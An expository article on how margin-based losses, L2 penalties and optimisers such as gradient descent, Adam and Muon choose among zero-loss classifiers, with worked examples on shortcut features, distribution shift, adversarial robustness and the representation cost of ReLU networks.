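# How margin-based losses and L2 penalties choose among zero-loss solutions, and whether the choice is robust to distribution shift and adversarial inputs

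## What does it mean to choose among solutions that all fit the data?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels match those given for a set of examples. With a large neural network, a match is usually easy to reach, and a great many settings of the weights achieve it. These settings all give the same labels on the training examples but different labels on later inputs. Since the training data can't distinguish between them, the choice depends on the loss that training minimises, any penalty on the weights, the optimisation algorithm and its starting point.

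A perfect fit to the training data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. In a well-known 2017 experiment, recounted in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a standard image dataset after replacing the training labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but failed on new images. Trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted just as well and also did well on new images. When Zhang and colleagues removed weight penalties and the other usual constraints on a network, accuracy on new images fell only slightly. So choosing a good solution doesn't require an explicit penalty, at least for that kind of test.

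The standard theory assumes that new data are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data, and the puzzle that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss arises under that assumption. In use, a classifier often receives data from a different distribution, and two solutions that look equally good under the assumption can then behave very differently.

### Scores, margins and losses

A linear classifier is the simplest model with this problem. An input x is a list of numbers, the weights w are a list of the same length, and the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin on an example is its true label times the score, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. A dataset is linearly separable if some w gives every training example a positive margin.

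Separability is easy to achieve when a model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than training examples. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) shows that when a linear model's inputs have far more coordinates than there are examples, with high probability some w makes the score equal the label on every example. Data can also be separable without overparameterisation. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each, and the data are separable because one coordinate equals the label.

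A loss function converts each margin m into a number, and training minimises the average or the sum of those numbers. Four losses matter here:

| Loss | Formula | m = −0.8 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 2.23 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Square | (1 − m)² | 3.24 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

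The hinge loss is exactly zero for any margin m of 1 or more, so all margins in that range minimise it equally. The square loss is zero only at a margin of exactly 1, and it is higher for a confident correct answer (m = 3) than for a coin-flip (m = 0). The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero. On separable data, growing the weights can always reduce them further, so the weights must go to infinity to drive the loss to zero, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. This growth doesn't change a linear model's predictions by itself, because doubling all the weights doubles every score without changing its sign. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector w. A "zero-loss solution" therefore means a setting of the weights whose training loss is zero or can be brought arbitrarily close to zero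 by scaling the weights up.

### Penalties that someone wrote down, and biases that nobody did

An explicit penalty is a term in the objective. The L2 penalty is λ‖w‖², a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, so training minimises loss + λ‖w‖². A larger λ gives smaller weights but a worse fit. Practitioners call it weight decay when the optimiser applies the penalty by shrinking the weights slightly at each update.

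Implicit bias is a preference for some zero-loss solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective. In the textbook example, given by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) starts at zero on a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations. It ends at the exact solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, although the objective has no term for that norm. They prove a similar result for the logistic loss, where the direction of the weight vector w tends to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the smallest-norm w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

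The bias toward one solution over another depends on the optimisation algorithm as much as on the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) stresses that different optimisers can minimise the same objective and still return different models. It is less clear how much of this applies to deep networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings, and proposes measuring the bias empirically by estimating the explicit penalty it resembles.

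### Stable features, shortcuts and shift

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the standard illustration, a set of training photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its relation to the label is the same in training and in use. The background is a shortcut feature, which correlates with the label in training but not reliably afterwards. Other papers call stable features "invariant" or "core" and shortcut features "spurious". Cows on grass and camels on sand form the majority groups. The minority groups are the examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as a cow on a beach.

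Average accuracy can hide total failure on a minority group. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*). A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on data with that mix but 0% on landbirds over water. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, reveals this failure and is the usual metric for Waterbirds.

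Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on.

The shortcut's correlation with the label may change in testing. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, formalize this by splitting each input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, only the core part has the same distribution in training and testing.

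Alternatively, some kinds of input may become more common and others rarer, while the probability of each label for any given input stays the same.

A shortcut's correlation with the label can flip without changing the correct label for any input. If shape fully determines the label, for example, a cow on sand is a cow both before and after the shift, and only the frequency of such pictures changes. Puli and colleagues conclude that with a perfect stable feature, the best predictor for the training distribution is also the best one after the shortcut flips. If a classifier fails after that flip, training produced a different solution even though a fully adequate one was available. But if the stable feature is right 80% of the time and the shortcut 90%, the best possible predictor on the training distribution follows the shortcut whenever the two conflict. When the correlation flips, the correct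 odds for a given input change as well. A better choice among perfect fits would not fix that, so the question of choice is isolated only when the stable feature is perfect.

### An example with two training points

A training set has two points, (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. The first coordinate is the stable feature and the second is the shortcut. Both points have the same margin, w₁ + 3w₂, so every weight vector w in the half-plane w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 has zero hinge loss.

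The smallest w in that half-plane is (0.1, 0.3), which points along (1, 3) and has norm √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Its margin on (1, 3) is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so nine tenths of the margin comes from the shortcut. If the shortcut flips, so that a +1 example becomes (1, −3), the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the prediction is wrong. The weights (1, 0) also have zero hinge loss, with a margin of 1 on both training points, and the flip doesn't change their margin because the weight on the shortcut is 0.

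An L2 penalty favours (0.1, 0.3) over (1, 0), although nothing in the training data does. Minimising the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖² gives exactly (0.1, 0.3) for any λ above 0 and up to 5. A λ above 5 shrinks both weights without changing their ratio.

Removing the penalty doesn't help much. Label times input is (1, 3) for both points, so every gradient step adds some multiple of (1, 3) to the weights. Starting from zero, gradient descent on any of the four losses can only produce weights in the ratio 1 to 3, which make the same predictions as (0.1, 0.3). This is a simple example of implicit bias. An algorithm that changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step would always choose the second weight and end up using the shortcut alone.

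The starting point can matter too. If training begins at (1, 0), the hinge loss is already zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. The logistic loss is still positive there, so gradient descent moves the weights to (1 + c, 3c), with c growing as training continues. The margin on the flipped example is then 1 − 8c, which becomes negative once c passes 1/8, when the training loss is still about 0.10 per example. Training with the logistic loss therefore lowers the training loss while moving from a solution that classifies correctly after the shift to one that does not.

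The harm from the flip depends on how large the shortcut is relative to the stable coordinate. If the stable coordinate has size a and the shortcut has size b, the smallest zero-loss solution gets a fraction b²/(a² + b²) of its margin from the shortcut, and it still classifies correctly after the flip if a is larger than b. The solution in the example fails because the shortcut has size 3, which is larger than the stable coordinate. If the shortcut had size 1/3, the smallest solution would be (0.9, 0.3), and its margin after the flip would be 0.8. The example also has no minority points, and including some would change the solution.

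### Robust to what?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier wrong. "Small" usually means that some norm of the change is at most ε. The L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that flips the predicted class. For a linear classifier and the L2 norm, this distance is the absolute score divided by ‖w‖.

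For (0.1, 0.3) at the training points this distance is 1/0.316 ≈ 3.16. For (1, 0) it is 1. So the solution that fails completely under the flip is more than three times harder to fool with a small perturbation. Two more zero-loss solutions fill in the picture:

| Weights | Norm | Margin in training | Margin after the flip | Distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1/3) | 0.33 | 1 | −1 | 3.00 |
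| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 1 | −0.8 | 3.16 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (4, −1) | 4.12 | 1 | 7 | 0.24 |

In this example, a classifier stays correct after the flip only if w₁ > 3w₂, and every such classifier has a distance below 6/√10 ≈ 1.90. So no classifier can have the full distance of 3.16 and also stay correct after the shift.

This is consistent, because a distance of 3.16 guarantees only that no change shorter than 3.16, in any direction, alters the classifier's answer, and flipping the shortcut from 3 to −3 is a change of length 6. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model which natural distribution shift does not imply. The Euclidean distance also treats all coordinates alike. The smallest attack on the classifier (1, 0) moves the point (1, 3) to (0, 3), which removes the stable feature. One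 might reasonably doubt whether a classifier that changes its answer there has been "fooled", but by this measure the change still counts as a weakness.

Experiments on real images show the same pattern, but not in every case. Moayeri and colleagues in 2022 tested twenty image networks trained on adversarially perturbed inputs, ten with L2 attacks and ten with L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur but leaves the shortcuts intact, all the models kept roughly the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction than the standard ones. On Waterbirds, all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks had a wider accuracy gap between majority and minority groups than the standard network of the same design.

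Their analysis of linear regression suggests why. The worst-case squared error under an L2 attack of size ε is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)². Because ε multiplies the norm of the weights, training against such attacks favours small weights, much as an L2 penalty does. A model can reduce the norm by spreading weight over a correlated shortcut. The reverse also happened when they tinted the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that colour correlated with class. The stronger the correlation, the better the networks held up under attack, provided the test images kept the tint.

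The two kinds of robustness do not always trade off. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports cases in which L-infinity perturbations of the training data raise accuracy on a test set with balanced groups. This happens when the shortcut is moderately correlated with the label, and it can persist under a strong correlation if the stable feature separates the classes more cleanly than the shortcut does. When the shortcut separates them more cleanly and the correlation is severe, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations can reduce accuracy. These results come from linear classifiers on synthetic two-dimensional data, because separability is hard to measure in real images.

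## Which linear classifier do the hinge loss and its relatives pick?

Gradient descent on the hinge loss alone stops at the first zero-loss solution it reaches, because an example with a margin of 1 or more adds nothing to the gradient. The final weights depend on the starting point, the step size and the order of the examples.

Two training examples are enough to show this. Let z be an example's label times its input, so that the example's margin is w·z. Example A has z = (1, 0), example B has z = (3, 3), and the training loss is the sum of their hinge losses. The loss is zero whenever w₁ ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1/3. The maximum-margin classifier is w = (1, 0), since no vector with w₁ ≥ 1 is shorter. Each gradient step adds to w the step size times z for every example whose margin is below 1.

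| Start | Step size | Examples per step | Final weights | Smallest margin ÷ norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | very small | both | (1, 0.14) | 0.99 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | both | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | one, A first | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | one, B first | (3, 3) | 0.71 |
| (1, 100) | any | any | (1, 100) | 0.01 |

All five runs end with zero hinge loss. In the first run, A and B together move the weights along (4, 3) until B's margin reaches 1. After that, only A contributes to the updates, which raise w₁ to 1 and leave w₂ at 0.14.

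The result is only partly arbitrary if training starts at zero, because its margin then has a lower bound. Let γ be the largest normalised margin that any classifier achieves on the data, R the length of the longest input and η the step size, and suppose the algorithm takes one example at a time. Every update moves w at least ηγ further along the maximum-margin direction, so after k updates ‖w‖ is at least kηγ. But an update happens only when w·z < 1, so it raises ‖w‖² by at most 2η + η²R². Together, these bounds give ‖w‖ ≤ (2 + ηR²)/γ. All margins are at least 1 when training ends, so the normalised margin is at least γ/(2 + ηR²), which is nearly half the maximum when the steps are small.

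The threshold of 1 matters for the margin. The older perceptron algorithm updates only on examples it gets wrong, which amounts to a threshold of 0. It also ends with no training errors, but Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that no reasonable lower bound holds for its margin.

### Adding an L2 penalty and letting it vanish

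With an L2 penalty, the solution no longer depends on the optimiser's path, because the hinge loss plus λ‖w‖² has exactly one minimiser for each λ > 0. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that on separable data the direction of this minimiser tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero.

With the hinge loss, the maximum-margin direction scaled to length 1/γ has zero loss and a penalty of λ/γ². A weight vector whose smallest margin is 1 − ε has a loss of at least ε, so it can't be the minimiser once λ is below εγ². The minimiser's smallest margin therefore rises to at least 1 as λ shrinks. It can't exceed 1, because shrinking the weights slightly would then reduce the penalty and leave the loss at zero. The minimiser is therefore the shortest weight vector whose smallest margin is 1, which is the maximum-margin classifier.

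In the example with A and B, the minimiser is (1, 0) for every λ up to 1/2. Between 1/2 and 3/2 it shrinks but keeps its direction. Above 10.5 the penalty keeps both margins below 1, and the minimiser is (4, 3)/(2λ), which points along the sum of the two z's. A weak penalty therefore selects the maximum-margin classifier, while a strong one selects something closer to the difference between the class averages. Soudry and colleagues also warn that a penalty of fixed strength generally doesn't give a maximum-margin solution.

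The logistic and exponential losses lead to the same limit. They are positive at every finite margin, so the weights grow without bound as λ goes to zero, and the limiting direction is the one with the lowest loss when the weights are very long. If two directions have smallest normalised margins m and m′, with m > m′, then at length r the first has a total exponential loss of at most n·e^(−rm) over n examples, and the second has at least e^(−rm′). The first is guaranteed to have the lower loss once r exceeds log(n)/(m − m′). For 1,000 examples and a margin difference of 0.01, that length is about 690.

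The theorem requires that, for every ε > 0, the loss C satisfies C(t(1 − ε))/C(t) → ∞ as t approaches either infinity or the finite margin at which the loss reaches zero. The hinge, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses meet this condition. A loss that falls only like 1/m as the margin m grows does not, because the ratio stays at 1/(1 − ε).

Rosset and colleagues suspected, from statistical intuition and some earlier boosting experiments, that a classifier trained with a moderate penalty would predict better than the limiting one. But they had also seen near-maximum-margin models do well.

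### The logistic loss without a penalty

Soudry and colleagues proved that plain gradient descent also finds the maximum-margin direction. Their theorem assumes separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small enough fixed step size, and it holds for any starting point. The proof has four steps.

First, the gradient is never zero at finite weights, because its inner product with any w* that separates the data is a sum of strictly negative terms, one per example. Gradient descent with small steps still drives the gradient towards zero. This can happen only if every margin goes to infinity, which requires the weights to grow without bound.

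Second, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. At a large margin m, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 5 and 6, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second. If the weights grow tenfold in the same direction, the margins become 50 and 60, and the first contributes about 22,000 times as much.

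Third, the weights are a running total of these pulls. If their direction converges, it must converge to a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the support vectors, which are the examples that share the smallest margin. This is the first-order condition for the maximum-margin problem, and because that problem is convex, a point that satisfies the condition is the optimum.

Fourth, the smallest margin g grows logarithmically with the number of steps t, because each step raises g by an amount proportional to e^(−g). The function log t grows this way, since its slope is 1/t, which equals e^(−log t).

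Formally, the weights after t steps are w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier. For almost every dataset, ρ(t) stays bounded, so the error in direction is of order 1/log t, and halving it requires squaring the number of steps. In degenerate cases, the error is of order log log t/log t. The training loss falls much faster, as 1/t.

The example with A and B shows how slow this is. For the exponential loss, with weights that start at zero and steps small enough to treat time as continuous, the equations can be solved exactly. In the solution, w₂ levels off at (1/5)·ln 8.5 ≈ 0.43 while w₁ grows like log t. The angle between w and the maximum-margin direction starts at 37 degrees and falls to about 10 degrees at t = 10, 3.5 at t = 1,000 and 1.8 at t = 1,000,000. The ratio w₂/w₁ doesn't reach 0.01 until t ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸.

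Convergence is far slower from a bad starting point. From (1, 100), B's gradient is negligible and w₂ stays at 100, while w₁ grows only logarithmically and doesn't reach 100 until about t = 10⁴³. The starting point therefore affects the result of any run of realistic length, even though it doesn't affect the limit. The hinge loss differs in theory because it never moves (1, 100), but the difference is nearly invisible in practice.

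Soudry and colleagues warn that validation loss can rise while the classifier is still improving, because the norm keeps growing. If the limiting classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the loss on that example grows with log t, and the total validation loss eventually rises. They saw this pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which the linear theorem doesn't cover. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the network's validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%.

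Most of the useful alignment may happen early, as it does in the example. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) tracks the cosine of the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction from the start of training rather than in the limit. In his simulations, the cosine levels off long before the norm of w does. He proves that, when no input has norm greater than 1, gradient descent quickly reaches a cosine of about γ, or √γ on favourable datasets.

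The guarantee is weaker than what the simulations show. For γ = 0.1, a cosine of √γ ≈ 0.32 means an angle of about 72 degrees. "Quickly" describes how the time depends on the permitted error, ignoring constants. The explicit bound depends on γ through a double exponential. For γ = 0.1, its upper bound on the time needed to improve the cosine by 0.1 is more than e^(10⁸⁶). The evidence for fast early alignment therefore comes from the simulations, and Bao lists closing the gap between them and the guarantee as an open problem.

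### The square loss, and the link to the regularisation path

The square loss selects by a different rule because it penalises margins above 1 as well as below. Suppose the model has enough weights to make every margin exactly 1. Gradient descent from zero then ends at the smallest-norm exact fit, because each step adds a combination of the training inputs and that fit is the only one in their span. From any other start, the part of the weights outside the span never changes, so descent ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point. A vanishing L2 penalty selects the smallest-norm fit regardless of the start.

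The smallest-norm exact fit and the maximum-margin classifier both minimise ‖w‖, but the first requires all margins to equal 1 and the second only requires them to be at least 1. The two solutions differ on examples A and B. The only exact fit is (1, −2/3), where the negative weight lowers B's margin from 3 to 1, and the normalised margin falls to 0.83.

They coincide when every training example is a support vector. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) relies on this being approximately true in high dimensions. Its inputs are Gaussian clusters with far more coordinates than examples, so the noise in different examples is almost orthogonal. The paper replaces the table of inner products between examples with its expected value, which makes every example a support vector.

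In each of these cases except the hinge loss, gradient descent without a penalty (started from zero, for the square loss) converges to the same direction as the penalised solution does when the penalty vanishes. Ji and colleagues proved a more general result for losses that never reach zero. They define the regularisation path as the curve of lowest-loss solutions with norm at most B, as B grows. Suppose the loss is convex and strictly decreasing, its infimum is not attained, and the gradient steps are small enough. Then if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges in direction, the other converges to the same direction.

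The proof uses the fact that a gradient descent step on a convex function never moves the weights further from a point whose loss is lower than the loss after the step. While the norm of the weights is below B, the path's solution of norm B has a lower loss than they do, so no step increases their distance from it. If descent converged to a different direction from the path's, it would at some stage have to move away from that solution, which would contradict that fact.

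The direction the two paths share doesn't always have the maximum margin. On separable data with n examples and inputs of norm at most 1, its margin is at least γ²/(2n), which is positive but can be tiny. Losses with power-law tails can lead to a direction with a poor margin, and for some losses neither path converges to a direction. The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, which isn't strictly decreasing. With that loss, the vanishing penalty gives the maximum-margin classifier, while gradient descent stops wherever the loss first reaches zero.

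| Loss | At large margins | Gradient descent, no penalty | L2 penalty shrinking to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | exactly 0 from m = 1 | the first zero-loss solution reached; depends on start, step size and order | maximum-margin classifier |
| Squared hinge | exactly 0 from m = 1 | a zero-loss solution that depends on the start | maximum-margin classifier |
| Logistic, exponential | positive, falls like e^(−m) | maximum-margin direction, with an error of order 1/log t | maximum-margin direction |
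| Power-law tail, such as 1/m | positive, falls like a power of m | a direction whose margin may be poor | the same direction |
| Square (when an exact fit exists) | grows like m² | the exact fit nearest the start; from zero, the one of smallest norm | the exact fit of smallest norm |

### Hinge losses that don't stop

The hinge loss can reach the maximum margin without a penalty if its threshold keeps rising. *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (Lizama, 2020) proposed a version called the complete hinge loss. Every example whose margin is at or below the threshold β adds its full z to the update. Once every margin exceeds β, the algorithm raises β by a fixed amount and continues.

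In the example, very small steps on the ordinary hinge loss end at (1, 1/7). Raising the threshold from 1 to k then takes the weights to (k, 1/7), because B's margin is already much larger than A's and only A contributes. The second weight, left over from B, stays at 1/7 while the first grows, so the direction tends to (1, 0). Equal increases in the threshold take the same number of steps, since A's contribution to each step stays the same size as its margin grows, whereas with the logistic loss it shrinks like 1/t.

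Lizama proved that the gap to the maximum margin closes at a rate of n/t, compared with 1/log t for the logistic loss. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the input space and that the threshold rises by more than γ times the step size. In related work, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) observed in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that when a simple network is trained with the ordinary hinge loss, gradients stay strong however close training is to convergence. Molitor, Needell and Ward's homotopic gradient descent also modifies hinge-loss training to reach the maximum margin.

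A similar shortcut works for the logistic and exponential losses. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient keeps the steps from shrinking as the gradient does, and Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that this improves the exponential loss's convergence rate to log t/√t. It is less clear how useful the extra speed is. In Lizama's test with a two-layer network on handwritten digits, the lowest test error seen during training was 1.39% with the complete hinge loss and 1.50% with normalised gradients on cross-entropy (the multi-class logistic loss).

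### The optimiser decides which norm counts

The results above all measure the weights by their Euclidean norm because gradient descent takes its steps in Euclidean geometry. Even small changes to the set-up alter the norm. For example, practitioners usually add an intercept b to the score, commonly by appending a constant 1 to every input. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine (the hinge loss with an L2 penalty) leaves b out of the norm. Mor and Carmon train the intercept with its own step size, and the ratio of the two step sizes determines how heavily b counts in the norm.

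Larger changes to the algorithm replace the norm. Each steepest descent method takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, measured in a chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that on linear models each method maximises the margin relative to its own norm. Changing the norm therefore changes the classifier chosen on the training set from the previous section, where both points have z = (1, 3) and the second coordinate is the shortcut.

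| Method, from zero | Norm of the weights | Solution with margin 1 | Share of margin from the shortcut | Margin after the flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent | L1 (sum of absolute weights) | (0, 1/3) | 100% | −1 |
| Gradient descent | L2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | −0.8 |
| Sign descent | L-infinity (largest absolute weight) | (1/4, 1/4) | 75% | −0.5 |

Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Here it relies on the shortcut less than the other two methods do, but it still fails when the shortcut is flipped.

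Adam, the standard optimiser for large neural networks, resembles sign descent. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. In the example, the gradient for the second weight is always three times the gradient for the first, so the division cancels the factor of 3 and Adam moves both weights equally. Soudry and colleagues had already found that, on a small dataset with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20, Adam had still not reached the L2 maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

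Theory has since identified the norm under some conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) credits Zhang and colleagues (2024) with showing that, for linear classifiers, Adam maximises the L-infinity margin on separable data when the learning rate (the step size) decays. Gronich and Vardi extend this result to a class of smooth networks, provided that the weights converge to a direction with a positive margin.

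Muon is a recent optimiser for weight matrices. It replaces the averaged gradient with a matrix that has the same singular vectors and all its singular values set to 1, and it maximises a margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weights. A two-class linear classifier has a single row of weights, whose spectral norm is its Euclidean length, so Muon's margin is the ordinary L2 margin. The two margins can differ when there are several classes, because the weights then form a matrix with more than one row.

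Gronich and Vardi report a 2024 result by Xie and Li about AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. For smooth models and losses, if AdamW's weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to a cap on the largest absolute weight. Combining weight decay with Adam's rescaling therefore gives a constraint in the L-infinity norm, even though the decay step looks like an L2 penalty.

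The requirement of a decaying learning rate matters. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies rates proportional to t^α. For a linear model, any negative α gives the L-infinity margin, again assuming that the direction converges. A constant rate (α = 0) falls in an intermediate range, where the paper proves the L-infinity result only if the direction of the gradient converges to a vector with no zero entries. Examples A and B fail that condition because their late gradients point along (1, 0). Whether the result holds without the condition is an open question.

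At higher learning rates, the preference for a fixed norm disappears. For a linear model this requires a learning rate that grows faster than √t, which is not used in practice, but for networks of more than two layers a constant rate is high enough. This happens because the running average of squared gradients fades at a fixed exponential rate, and if training is fast enough, the current gradients become too small to affect it. The large gradients from early training then permanently fix the ratios between the divisors, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate step size for each weight. It maximises a weighted L2 margin whose weighting depends on the early part of the run, so two runs on the same data can end in different directions.

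These results also assume that ε, a small constant that real implementations add to Adam's divisor, is zero. With a positive ε, gradients eventually become so small that ε dominates the divisor and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. A 2021 analysis of a simplified Adam found that the L2 margin is the relevant one in that regime. Gronich and Vardi checked how soon this happens by training three-layer networks on 1,024 images of digits with the default ε of 10⁻⁸. The margins matched those for ε = 0 through most of training. Late in the runs with faster-decaying learning rates, the L-infinity margin slipped and the L2 margin rose. When training stopped, at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps, the schedules still ranked by L-infinity margin in the order that the theory without ε predicts.

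## What does an L2 penalty pick in a neural network?

In a linear model, different weight vectors compute different functions, so a penalty on the weights directly penalizes the function. In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, some with a much larger norm than others. An L2 penalty therefore ranks functions by the smallest norm of any weights that compute them. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) call this smallest norm the representation cost and argue that it is the real bias of learning with very large networks.

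### The cost of one neuron

The simplest network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, where ReLU is the function max(0, z). Each neuron has input weights w, a bias b and an output weight v, and contributes v·max(0, w·x + b) to the score of an input x. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves this contribution unchanged.

A neuron's L2 penalty is half the sum of its squared weights, ½(‖w‖² + v²), leaving the bias out for now. Since (‖w‖ − |v|)² can't be negative, the penalty is at least |v|·‖w‖. The two are equal when |v| = ‖w‖, which rescaling can always achieve, so the smallest penalty for a given product |v|·‖w‖ is the product itself. For example, a neuron with ‖w‖ = 8 and v = 0.5 has a penalty of 32.125. Rescaling it to ‖w‖ = 2 and v = 2 reduces the penalty to 4 without changing what the neuron computes.

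The network's total penalty is then the sum of |v|·‖w‖ over its neurons. If we rescale every w to length 1, this is the sum of the |v|, which is an L1 norm. So an L2 penalty on all the weights acts like an L1 penalty on neurons.

If the input weights were frozen and only the output weights penalised, the penalty would be half the sum of the v², and splitting one neuron into k identical copies would divide its penalty by k. Under the L1 penalty, the same split leaves the total unchanged. The L1 penalty can be lowered by merging two neurons that respond to the same training examples and have output weights of the same sign, but input weights in different directions. Once both are rescaled to |v| = 1, they can be replaced with one neuron whose input weights and bias are the sums of theirs. The output on the training examples stays the same, and the penalty falls because ‖w₁ + w₂‖ is smaller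 than ‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖.

A network without biases can fit the earlier two-point training set, with (1, 3) labelled +1 and (−1, −3) labelled −1, in more than one way. One neuron that uses only the first coordinate, with product 0.1, and another that uses only the second, with product 0.3, together output 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1 on the first point, for a total penalty of 0.4. A single neuron with input weights along (1, 3) and a product of √0.1 ≈ 0.316 also outputs 1 there, and no network can do so with a smaller penalty. A mirror-image neuron fits the second point.

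Together these two neurons compute 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ for every input, which is the linear maximum-margin classifier. Adding more neurons wouldn't change the function the penalty selects, so here the network relies on the shortcut as much as the linear model did.

More generally, Savarese and colleagues show that with N training examples, some minimiser of the penalised loss needs at most N + 1 neurons. However, these results describe the global minimum, which gradient descent may not find because the penalised loss isn't convex in the weights.

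### With one input, the penalty controls bending

When the input is a single number, a neuron's contribution is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. The slope changes by |v|·|w| at the kink, which is exactly the neuron's cost. Adding up the neurons gives the total change of slope, written ∫|f″(x)|dx. Savarese and colleagues proved that the cost of a function f is

max( ∫|f″(x)|dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

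The second term is needed because a straight line has no kinks but still has a penalty. For example, f(x) = x takes two neurons, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and its penalty is 2.

For fitting a set of points exactly, joining neighbouring points with straight lines, and choosing the two outer slopes well, always achieves the lowest cost. But other functions often achieve it too. Three curves through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) illustrate this:

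| Curve | Where the slope changes | Cost, biases free | Cost, biases penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight lines between the points | by 1 at x = 1 and by 1 at x = 2 | 2 | 3.65 |
| Slope rises evenly from 0 to 2 | everywhere between x = 1 and x = 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Flat, then slope 2 | by 2 at x = 1.5 | 2 | 3.61 |

With free biases, the penalty doesn't distinguish between the three. Savarese and colleagues fitted networks with 20 and 100 neurons to the same ten points with a weak penalty. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions.

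The last column uses a result from Boursier and Flammarion (2023), *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. When the penalty includes the bias, a neuron contributes |v|·√(w² + b²) to it. The neuron's kink is at x = −b/w, so this contribution equals the change of slope times √(1 + x²). If a straight-line term is left unpenalised, the total penalty becomes ∫√(1 + x²)|f″(x)|dx. They prove that exactly one function that fits the data minimises this penalty. It has at most n − 1 kinks for n points, and under some conditions on the data, no other fit has fewer. When the biases are not penalised, some of the minimisers have infinitely many kinks.

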